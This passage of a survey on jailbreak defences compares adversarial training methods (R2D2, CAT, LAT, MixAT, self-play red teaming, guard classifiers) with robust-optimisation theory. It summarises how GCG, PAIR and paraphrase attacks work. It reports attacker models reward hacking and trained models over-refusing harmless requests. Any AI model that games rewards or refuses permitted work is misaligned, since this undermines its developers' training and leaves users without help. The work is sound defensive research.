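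Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write steps 3 and 4 as the sum of three losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} + \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}\Big]$$

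Here $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $x$ is the harmful request, $\delta$ is the change the search found, $y$ is the refusal and $\hat{y}$ is the harmful answer. The pair $(x_u, y_u)$ is a harmless request with a good answer. The toward loss trains the model to refuse, and the away loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues, who used an earlier version of this objective, needed the utility loss to stop the model from refusing every prompt.

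### From manual red teaming to R2D2

For a long time, the attacker was a person. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies relied on manual red teaming, and that defences built into the model rarely went beyond fine-tuning on safety datasets. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes standard safety training as a cycle in which developers look for loopholes in a fixed model, retrain it to close them, and start again. *MAGIC* (2026) calls this "passive patching", because the defence always lags behind the newest attacks.

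An automated attacker can run at every training step, but early attempts at this didn't make language models more robust. The first method that did was HarmBench's R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), in which GCG keeps improving a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each training step draws eight prompts from the pool and runs five more steps of GCG on each. Every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

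The pool makes the method practical by reducing the computing time it needs. A run of 500 training steps uses 4,000 improved prompts. Building each one from scratch would take 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, or about 1,300 hours for all of them. With the pool, the run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped against every attack they tried, but less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. They concluded that training may need to include several different attacks.

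R2D2 also partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, an unintended result of training on harmful requests that were mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely. Polite phrasing also got it to comply with harmful requests.

### Searching over embeddings instead of words

GCG is slow because text is discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG uses the gradient to pick promising swaps, but it has to run the model to check whether a swap works. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and 5 backward passes (gradient calculations) to find one attack for R2D2.

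Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), doesn't search over text at all. A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. CAT adds a small vector to each embedding and improves these additions by following the gradient:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^{t})\right)$$

Each step of size $\alpha$ makes the harmful answer more likely, and a limit $\epsilon$ caps every addition at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model. A slightly changed embedding is still a valid input, so the search can follow the gradient without testing hundreds of candidates. Ten steps need only 10 forward and 10 backward passes.

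CAPO, a variant from the same paper, does without the utility data. It compares the trained model with the original model $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

The number $h$ measures how much training has shifted the model's preference towards the refusal. CAPO minimises $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. This favours a shift of a fixed size and penalises anything larger, which keeps the model close to the original and makes it less likely to start refusing everything. A smaller $\beta$ sets a larger target, which makes the model more robust but less useful.

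Xhonneux and colleagues found that training a model to resist the altered embeddings also helps it resist real prompts, even though the embeddings usually match no real token. After CAPO training, Phi-3-mini resisted GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on all 40 test requests. A Gemma model trained with CAPO but without the attack became no more robust, so the gain came from the attack and not from extra fine-tuning on refusals. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for why the protection carries over to text.

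Robustness doesn't always carry over to other attacks. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT training. The ranking of methods can also differ between papers. On Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 10% after CAT and 40% after R2D2. *MixAT* (2025) reports the opposite order for the released models, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. Both evaluations used 40 HarmBench requests.

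### Activations and paraphrases

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the search further inside the model, to the activations passed between its layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argue that models represent more abstract features there, so training might weaken the circuitry behind a harmful behaviour and not just the model's response to the usual triggers. They perturb four layers at once, only at the prompt's token positions, and choose the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most likely.

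They compared plain refusal training of Llama-3-8B with refusal training that added both embedding and activation attacks.

| Attack success rate on Llama-3-8B | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
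| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement on three of the four attacks, but it made PAIR more successful. Adding the attacks took about nine times the compute of refusal training and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that in some cases most of the successes their automatic judge counted may be false alarms.

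Their model answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. But when Liu and colleagues applied LAT to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless requests it answered on XSTest, a harder test, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

The main weakness of embedding attacks is that they only search near the original wording, and a persuasive paraphrase of the same request can lie far outside that region. *MixAT* addresses this by first rewriting the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, so that the search starts from a prompt that is already an attack. It then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request with gradient steps, which take little compute. It uses rewritten requests in about half the training batches and the original requests in the rest.

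The table gives the paper's results and cost estimates for Zephyr-7B. The any-attack ASR is the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeds.

| Method | What the search changes | Training time | Cost | Any-attack ASR | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | | | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | Suffix | 16 h on eight A100s | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
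| CAT | Embeddings | 6 h 40 min on two A100s | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT (two versions) | Activations | 1 h 40 min on one H200 | $8 | 97.5% and 52.5% | 93.2% and 38.4% |
| MixAT | Paraphrase and embeddings | 4 h on two A100s | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | Paraphrase, suffix and embeddings | 16 h on one H200 | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% |

With 40 test requests, each one is worth 2.5 points, so small differences mean little, but MixAT's lead is much too large to be explained by this. However, MixAT also makes the larger models refuse far too many harmless requests. The MixAT versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B answered only 40% to 47% of the harmless XSTest requests, while the undefended models answered at least 98%.

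One of the smaller experiments in *MixAT* helps test whether fixed data can replace an attacker. It compares the paper's normal training with a static version that generates every attack in advance against the original model. On Zephyr-7B, the any-attack ASR was 12.5% with normal training and 25% with the static version. On Llama-3-8B, the two figures were 25% and 52.5%. Attacks on an old version of the model are therefore less useful for training than attacks on the current one. The static version still beat CAT on both models. It gave no extra weight to stored attacks that the model resisted poorly, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost robustness reweighting could recover.

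CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the losses over the attacked prompts. Zhang and colleagues replace only this average with KL-DRO.

### How much cheaper are embedding attacks?

The compute gap between R2D2 and the other methods depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million passes through the model for R2D2 and 553,000 for CAPO, which gives their headline ratio of 299. Using their count for CAT, 234,000, would make the ratio about 700. Sheshadri and colleagues find that R2D2 needs over 700 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. In the dollar estimates above, R2D2 costs about ten times as much as CAT.

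Counting passes exaggerates the gap because a graphics processor can score many of GCG's candidates at the same time. The count also depends on Xhonneux and colleagues' assumption that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps with batches of 256. Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps of eight prompts, for which the search would need only about 10 million passes.

Embedding attacks still clearly require less compute, and the saving is largest for developers who would otherwise run GCG throughout training. In MixAT, training compute rose almost eightfold when only 10% of the training attacks were GCG suffixes, even though each search stopped after 100 steps.

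### Training on short suffixes protects against longer ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but they take more memory and time to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on shorter suffixes, with length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$, is enough to resist suffixes of length $M$.

They prove this for a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt consists of example points from a linear function, and it has to predict the function's value at a new point. The attacker appends extra examples and may shift each of them by a limited distance, which stands in for choosing suffix tokens from a limited vocabulary. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and the test uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the upper bound on the error grows with

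$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

If an attack becomes four times as long, the training suffixes therefore need to be only twice as long to keep this ratio constant. For a model trained on 20-token suffixes, lengthening the attack from 20 to 120 tokens raises the ratio from 0.22 to 0.55.

The proof doesn't cover real language models, so Fu and colleagues trained five of them against GCG with suffixes of different lengths. The attack success rate rose with the ratio, as the theory predicts. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. The training therefore protected the models against prompts that weren't in the training data, but those prompts were longer versions of the same attack. The result gives no reason to expect protection against paraphrases or translations.

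### Attackers that learn

GCG and CAT start a new search for every prompt. A learned attacker is a language model that is trained to rewrite requests and can eventually produce an attack in a single reply. *MAGIC* notes that most earlier work of this kind kept the attacker partly fixed or trained it offline. Newer methods update the attacker and the defender together.

Liu and colleagues do this with one model that plays both roles, in a method they call Self-RedTeam. Each round of the game goes as follows:

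1. The model, as attacker, receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. It reasons privately and rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The same model, as defender, sees only the rewritten request, reasons privately and replies.
4. A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
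5. Both roles receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the shared parameters.

The defender gains points for a harmless reply and for refusing exactly when it should, and loses points otherwise. The attacker's game score is the defender's with the sign reversed. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
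| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The harmless requests matter because a defender that received only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The attacker earns a separate reward for keeping a request's original intent, and both the attacker and the defender earn another for following the required format.

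Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender replies safely to every prompt. For the proof, they score any unsafe reply at −1 and any refusal at zero or more. If some prompt got an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and a reply counts as safe if the judge classifies it as safe.

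The experiments used five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour removed. The training prompts were 26,000 plain requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, and the defender saw the rest unchanged. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and that of AutoDAN fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. An attack that spreads the request over several turns of conversation fell only from 76% to 66%.

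### Does it help to train the attacker too?

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. They report that training against an evolving attacker gave "an additional 17.33% improvement in safety robustness" over this baseline. The figure comes from Qwen2.5-14B alone. It matches the average relative change across 11 measures, two of which are rates of answering harmless requests, so it is not a 17.33-point fall in attack success rate. More than half of it comes from one measure, on which the attack success rate fell from 0.3% to zero, a 100% relative improvement. Without that measure, the average is about 9%.

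The same calculation gives mixed results for the other four models. The table also shows success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, the hardest test for most of the models.

| Model | ASR on disguised prompts, fixed training prompts | ASR on disguised prompts, evolving attacker | Average relative improvement, 11 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
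| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | −0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 13.8% |

The evolving attacker improved every model's results on the disguised prompts by 4.5 to 19.2 points. On HarmBench's attack prompts, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with it.

All of these models also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general quality. Without those conversations, training against the evolving attacker had a larger advantage. The success rate of disguised prompts was 27.2% instead of 51.4% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 31.8% instead of 59.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. But both kinds of defender became much worse at following ordinary instructions.

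The "static attacker" baseline is weaker than its name suggests. It has no attacker model, only a fixed set of prompts, and the training data that Liu and colleagues describe contains only plain requests, so the baseline defender seems never to have trained on a disguised prompt. It also trained on fewer examples, since the attacker's rewrites enlarged the training set by 50%. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of an attacker that adapts from the benefit of training on any disguised prompts at all. A fixed set of varied jailbreaks, reweighted towards the ones the model handles worst, would be a harder baseline to beat.

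There is better evidence that training the defender alongside the attacker keeps attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic. When they trained both, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

Self-play adds a modest amount of training time. It took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone, and each experiment took about two to four hours on four H200 processors. With the extra training on ordinary conversations, self-play and defender-only training took almost the same time on Llama-3.1-8B.

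### What can go wrong between attacker and defender

Sharing one set of parameters between the attacker and defender saves memory but can mix up their roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) warns that a shared model may refuse to write attacks, and instead trains two separate models, each with its own reward. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of the time when playing the attacker, while the Qwen models almost never did.

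An attacker can also earn rewards without finding real jailbreaks. In Self-RedTeam's experiment with a fixed defender, only about 60% of the attacker's rewrites kept the intent of the original request. *CHASE* (2026), which trains its attacker without examples of known jailbreaks, lists this reward hacking as one of two failures that destabilise simple versions of the loop. To counter it, *CHASE* multiplies the parts of the attacker's reward instead of adding them, so a high score on one part can't make up for a zero on another. The other failure is that the defender loses its usefulness, which *CHASE* addresses by hardening the model in two stages.

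The training loop in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) is closer to reweighting. One model again plays both attacker and defender, but the system stores the cases where the attacker failed to break through or the defender failed to refuse, and trains on them again later. For the defender, this amounts to upweighting hard examples in data that an attacker keeps supplying.

### The same loop for a safety classifier

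The defender can also be a guardrail, a classifier that many systems place in front of the answering model to read each prompt and block the unsafe ones. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a classifier, DARWIN-Guard, against an attacker that keeps a growing collection of strategies for disguising unsafe prompts. A new strategy enters the collection only if it works often enough against a test model. The attacker combines strategies and uses the classifier's responses to choose what to try next.

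For each training prompt, the attacker makes a limited number of attempts to disguise it so that the classifier mislabels it, and stops at the first success. If every attempt fails, the last one becomes the training example. The classifier then trains on both the disguised prompt and the original, with the correct label and equal weight for each. The attacker also disguises harmless prompts so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat every elaborate prompt as an attack.

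DARWIN-Guard caught 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average over nine benchmarks and let through nearly all the prompts in six harmless datasets. Because the language model stays unchanged, it loses none of its general ability, and one classifier can protect several models. Qi and colleagues also tested their attacker on models trained with *MAGIC* and a similar method to resist learned attackers, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against each.

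## Can reweighting protect against an attack that is not in the data?

Group DRO and KL-DRO give an attack no weight if the training data contains no example of it. The trained model may still resist that attack, but only if what it learned from known attacks carries over to the new one. An attacker in the training loop can add to the training data, because its search produces new prompts.

### An absent attack has zero weight

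Every DRO method has an uncertainty set, the collection of data distributions over which it takes the worst case. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. For a training set, the support is simply the examples in it. Under KL-DRO, the worst case never leaves that support:

1. KL-DRO gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, where $p_i$ is its original weight, $\ell_i$ its loss and $\lambda$ the temperature.
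2. A prompt outside the training data has $p_i = 0$.
3. At any temperature above zero, $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$ is finite, so the new weight is also zero, however high the loss.
4. The loss on that prompt therefore doesn't appear in the objective and can't influence any update.

Group DRO also cannot give weight to an attack that is missing from the training data, because it changes the proportions of the groups, and each group contains only training examples. CVaR has the same limit because it spreads its weight only over training examples.

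Suppose there is a fifth attack family besides the four with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0. The model's loss on it is 6.0, but the training set has no examples of it, so its weight is zero at both temperature 1 and temperature 0.5. If instead one training prompt in 1,000 comes from the fifth family and the other four share the rest equally, its weight becomes 0.12 at temperature 1 and 0.92 at temperature 0.5. Reweighting can therefore act on an attack with only a few examples, but someone has to find the attack first.

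### Some uncertainty sets can leave the data

KL is one of a family of divergences, some of which allow probability on unseen inputs. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines each divergence by a function $\phi(s)$, where $s$ is the ratio of an input's new probability to its old one. For an input whose old probability was zero, the penalty per unit of new probability is the slope that $\phi$ approaches as $s$ grows.

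| Divergence | $\phi(s)$ | Price per unit of probability on an unseen input |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $s\log s - s + 1$ | Infinite |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(s-1)^2$ | Infinite |
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\lvert s-1\rvert$ | 1/2 |
| Reverse KL | $-\log s + s - 1$ | 1 |
| Neyman $\chi^2$ | $(s-1)^2/s$ | 1 |

Distributions in the uncertainty set can put some probability outside the training examples unless the penalty for doing so is infinite. Researchers often rule this out by restricting the set to reweightings of the data.

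Total variation shows what the unrestricted version involves. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For all distributions $Q$ within a distance $r$ of the training data, Kuhn and colleagues give the worst-case loss as

$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat{P})\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;=\; r\,\max_{z}\,\ell(z) \;+\; (1-r)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}$$

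where $z$ ranges over every possible input. The worst distribution takes the fraction $r$ of the data with the lowest losses and moves its probability to the input with the highest loss anywhere. The formula needs a compact set of inputs and an upper semicontinuous loss. Both conditions hold automatically if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for text up to a maximum length.

With $r = 0.25$, the worst case in the example drops the family with a loss of 0.2. If the highest loss anywhere is the fifth family's 6.0, the worst-case loss is $0.25 \times 6.0 + 0.25 \times (0.3 + 0.4 + 2.0) = 2.175$. The restricted version replaces 6.0 with 2.0, the highest loss in the data, and gives 1.175. A developer can compute 1.175 from the training set, but somebody has to find a prompt with a loss of 6.0 before anyone can compute 2.175.

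That search would be almost unbounded, because total variation treats a paraphrase of a training prompt and a random string as equally far from the data. Taken literally, the maximum also covers mislabelled examples, such as a harmless request paired with a refusal, and a good model should have a high loss on these. So the developer would need an attacker to find prompts and a judge to decide which ones the model should refuse.

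### Moving examples at a cost

Wasserstein DRO limits the search to an uncertainty set containing every distribution within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training data. Kuhn and colleagues explain this distance by comparing two distributions to two piles of sand. The distance is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where $c(z, z_0)$ is the work of moving one unit of sand from $z_0$ to $z$.

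Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, point out that KL and similar divergences work well when the support is fixed, while a Wasserstein set also includes distributions with different support. They use the following identity:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat{P})\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim\hat{P}}\Big[\max_{z}\big\{\ell(z) - \gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]\right\}$$

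This formula resembles the KL-DRO formula, with a penalty coefficient $\gamma$ in place of the temperature. But it takes a maximum over new inputs $z$ for each training example $z_0$, whereas KL-DRO uses only the losses of the training examples.

In an invented example, a harmful prompt has a loss of 0.01, a paraphrase at distance 1 has a loss of 1.5, and a translation at distance 3 has a loss of 4.0. The attacker picks the version with the highest value, which is its loss minus $\gamma$ times its distance. If $\gamma = 1$, the attacker picks the translation, which has a value of $4.0 - 3 = 1.0$ against 0.5 for the paraphrase. If $\gamma = 1.4$, the attacker picks the paraphrase, which has a value of 0.1 against −0.2 for the translation. If $\gamma = 2$, both have a lower value than the original prompt's 0.01, so the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged.

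Sinha and colleagues turn the identity into a training algorithm for a fixed price:

1. Draw an example from the training data.
2. Search for the changed version with the highest loss after subtracting the cost.
3. Update the model on the changed version.

The search in step 2 acts as an attacker, so the procedure is a form of attacker-in-the-loop training. Because changing the label has infinite cost, the search can change only the input. In refusal training, a harmful request would keep its refusal label however the attacker rewrote it, which is correct only if the rewritten request keeps the harmful intent.

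Ordinary adversarial training lets every example move by up to $\epsilon$. Staib and Jegelka (2017) prove in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that its loss equals the worst-case loss over an $\infty$-Wasserstein set, which limits the largest distance any example moves. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for a distance that forbids label changes. By contrast, *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds no strong theoretical link between adversarial training and sets based on divergences such as KL.

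Other Wasserstein sets limit the average distance, which makes the attacker stronger. With two prompts and an average limit of 1, the attacker can move the more vulnerable prompt by 2 and leave the other alone. A model that withstands this attacker also withstands the ordinary one. But in Staib and Jegelka's experiments on handwritten digits, ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step attack still gave the best results. They suggest that the search for the stronger attack may not have reached the optimum.

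Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change to an example is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common unit whose output is not smooth, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the loss is smooth and the penalty $\gamma$ for changing an example is high enough, the problem has a single peak that gradient steps can find, and training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. A high penalty also keeps the changed example close to the original, so the guarantees cover only small to moderate changes. The guarantees also assume continuous inputs, which suits embeddings better than words.

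### Choosing an uncertainty set

Adversarial training is therefore also a form of DRO. Developers choosing between reweighting and an attacker are deciding which distributions the worst case can come from.

| Uncertainty set | What the worst case can change | Search for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of groups (group DRO) | The proportions of the groups | None |
| KL, Pearson $\chi^2$, CVaR | The weight of each training example | None |
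| Restricted total variation | The weight of each training example | None |
| Unrestricted total variation | Weights, plus a fraction $r$ of the probability on any input | Over all inputs |
| Wasserstein | The examples themselves, at a cost | Around each training example |

The Lévy-Prokhorov set combines these changes by letting a fraction $r$ of the probability go anywhere and the rest move by at most $r$. Its worst-case loss has the same formula as for total variation, except that the CVaR term replaces each training loss with the highest loss within distance $r$ of that example. So the theory allows for combining an attacker that finds new prompts with a reweighting that concentrates on the worst of them, as Zhang and colleagues do.

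Researchers have also used both kinds of set to train language models outside the work on jailbreaks. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents a KL version and a Wasserstein version of direct preference optimization, a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. Both versions did better than the standard method when the test preferences differed from the training preferences.

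### A bad prompt inside a good group

Group DRO can miss failures even when they are in the data. If 199 prompts in a group of 200 have a loss of 0.05 and one has a loss of 5, the group's mean loss is about 0.075. If every prompt in a second group of 200 has a loss of 0.2, the second group has the higher mean, so group DRO moves weight toward it and away from the first group, including the prompt with a loss of 5.

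Group DRO assumes that the content of each group stays fixed, but an attacker who finds the bad prompt can send it every time, which raises the average loss to 5. The group mean only weakly limits the loss on such a prompt. If losses can't be negative, a mean of 0.075 over 200 prompts allows one of them to have a loss of 15.

Weighting examples individually greatly increases the prompt's weight. As one of 400 prompts, it starts with 0.25% of the total. KL-DRO raises that to about 25% at temperature 1 and about 98% at temperature 0.5. CVaR over the worst 1% of the data, which is four prompts, also gives it 25%.

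Splitting the groups more finely helps if someone knows where to split. Li and colleagues examined a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and found large errors for some combinations of age and race that did not show up in separate breakdowns by age and by race. The finest possible split puts each prompt in its own group, which is the same as weighting individual examples.

### Why free weights can bring back the average

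Weighting individual examples also has a theoretical problem. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved three results, each with its own conditions, about classifiers trained on the worst reweighting within a limit on a divergence such as KL.

The simplest result concerns the error rate, where an example's loss is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. If one classifier has a lower error rate than another on the original data, it also has a lower error rate under the worst reweighting, as long as that worst-case rate is below 100%. With only two possible losses, the worst reweighting moves weight from the correct examples to the wrong ones, and how much it can move depends on the share of wrong examples, not on which examples they are.

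Attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of prompts is also an average of zeros and ones, so the same reasoning applies. With a KL radius of 0.5, a model with an ASR of 2% has a worst-case ASR of about 27%, and a model with 4% has about 35%. Ranking models by worst-case ASR always gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary ASR, so a developer would learn nothing more from it about which model is safer.

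The other two results concern training with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. If the classifier can represent any function and the true data distribution is known, one solution to the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the original distribution. With limited data and a real model, every stationary point of robust training (where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises large errors more heavily, which makes training more sensitive to outliers. The stationary-point result applies to models with a single numerical output, such as a two-class classifier.

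This argument shows that robustness in the training loss doesn't guarantee robustness in the error rate. Reweighting can still have an effect, since a steeper loss can produce a different model when capacity is limited. Unlike the argument by Zhai and colleagues, this one doesn't require the model to fit all its training data. Refusal training meets the argument's conditions only loosely, because a language model produces a whole answer rather than a single score.

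Hu, Niu and colleagues blame the freedom to weight each example separately. They propose giving all the examples in a user-defined group the same weight, as group DRO does, so that the three theorems no longer hold. They compared the methods on eight datasets with linear models. On a letter-recognition task, they measured the error rate on the original data and under the worst reweighting of predefined subcategories.

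| Training method | Original data | Worst reweighting of subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Worst case over single examples | 28.0% | 60.1% |
| Worst case over groups | 34.2% | 43.0% |

Weighting single examples did worse than average-loss training on both measures. Weighting groups protected better against changes in subcategory proportions but nearly doubled the ordinary error rate. The equal weights that make this protection possible also hide the bad prompt in the group of 200, so a developer has to choose between keeping the protection and exposing that prompt. Neither choice gives any weight to the fifth family.

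### Protection through generalisation

An attack that is not in the data gets zero weight, but training can still protect against it. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one attack family changes how it responds to others. A model that learns to recognise a harmful request under many disguises may also recognise it under a new one.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides evidence for this. Its defence selects a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and learns how strongly to scale them. The training data normally includes plain harmful prompts, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, but the paper also reports training the defence on each kind alone.

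| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected, on average | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| GCG only | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 10.08% |

The version trained on plain prompts had no jailbreaks among its harmful examples, yet it rejected almost as many attacks as the version trained on all three kinds. The support argument can't explain this result, because it describes the objective and not what the model learns from it. Still, these rates are averages over attacks, so they could hide a low rejection rate on one family.

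Generalisation is also uneven. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, plain refusal training protected the model against GCG but made PAIR more successful. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a class of jailbreaks that work because refusals generalise less widely than other abilities. These jailbreaks use forms of input that are common in pretraining but rare in safety training, such as encoded requests, so the model can read the request but its refusal training doesn't carry over.

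How much must carry over can be written as a bound. Suppose that moving a prompt by a distance $d$, while the right answer stays the same, changes the loss by at most $K d$. Then for a new attack distribution $Q$ and any mixture $M$ of the training groups,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta) + K\,W(Q, M)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean loss of group $g$ and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The loss on $M$ can't exceed the worst group's loss, and moving the prompts from $M$ to $Q$ adds at most $K$ times the distance.

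The bound is useful only if the new attack is close to known ones and the loss changes slowly between them, meaning $K$ is small. If the worst group's loss is 0.1 and the new attack is at distance 0.5, the bound is 1.1 for $K = 2$ and 5.1 for $K = 10$. $K$ is probably often large for language models, since a short jailbreak suffix can turn a near-certain refusal into a harmful answer. Group DRO directly lowers only the worst group's loss, while adversarial training also trains on points near the data and so can reduce how quickly the loss rises there.

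Training against an attacker also requires an assumption about distance. Staib and Jegelka show that if the true distribution lies within $\epsilon_1$ of the training data, training with a radius of $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ protects against changes of size $\epsilon_2$ on the true distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside that radius.

To beat ordinary training on the same data, reweighting also needs extra weight on the hardest known attacks to carry over to a new attack better than equal weight on all of them. In the example, KL-DRO at temperature 1 puts 65% of the weight on the fourth family. That helps against the fifth if the two work in similar ways. If the fifth is closer to the first, which now has only 11% of the weight, equal weights might protect the model better. *AttentionSwitch* varied the training examples and not their weights, so its results can't show which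 weighting carries over better. A direct test would leave one attack family out of the data, train with and without reweighting on the rest, and compare the two models on the missing family.

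## What has been achieved on fixed safety data without an attacker?

In the closest controlled test of group DRO on a safety task, most of the benefit came from drawing training examples equally from each group, and the worst-group objective added very little. Training on new examples, especially disguised harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, has achieved much more, cutting attack success rates even for attacks absent from the training data.

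### Group DRO on a dialect filter

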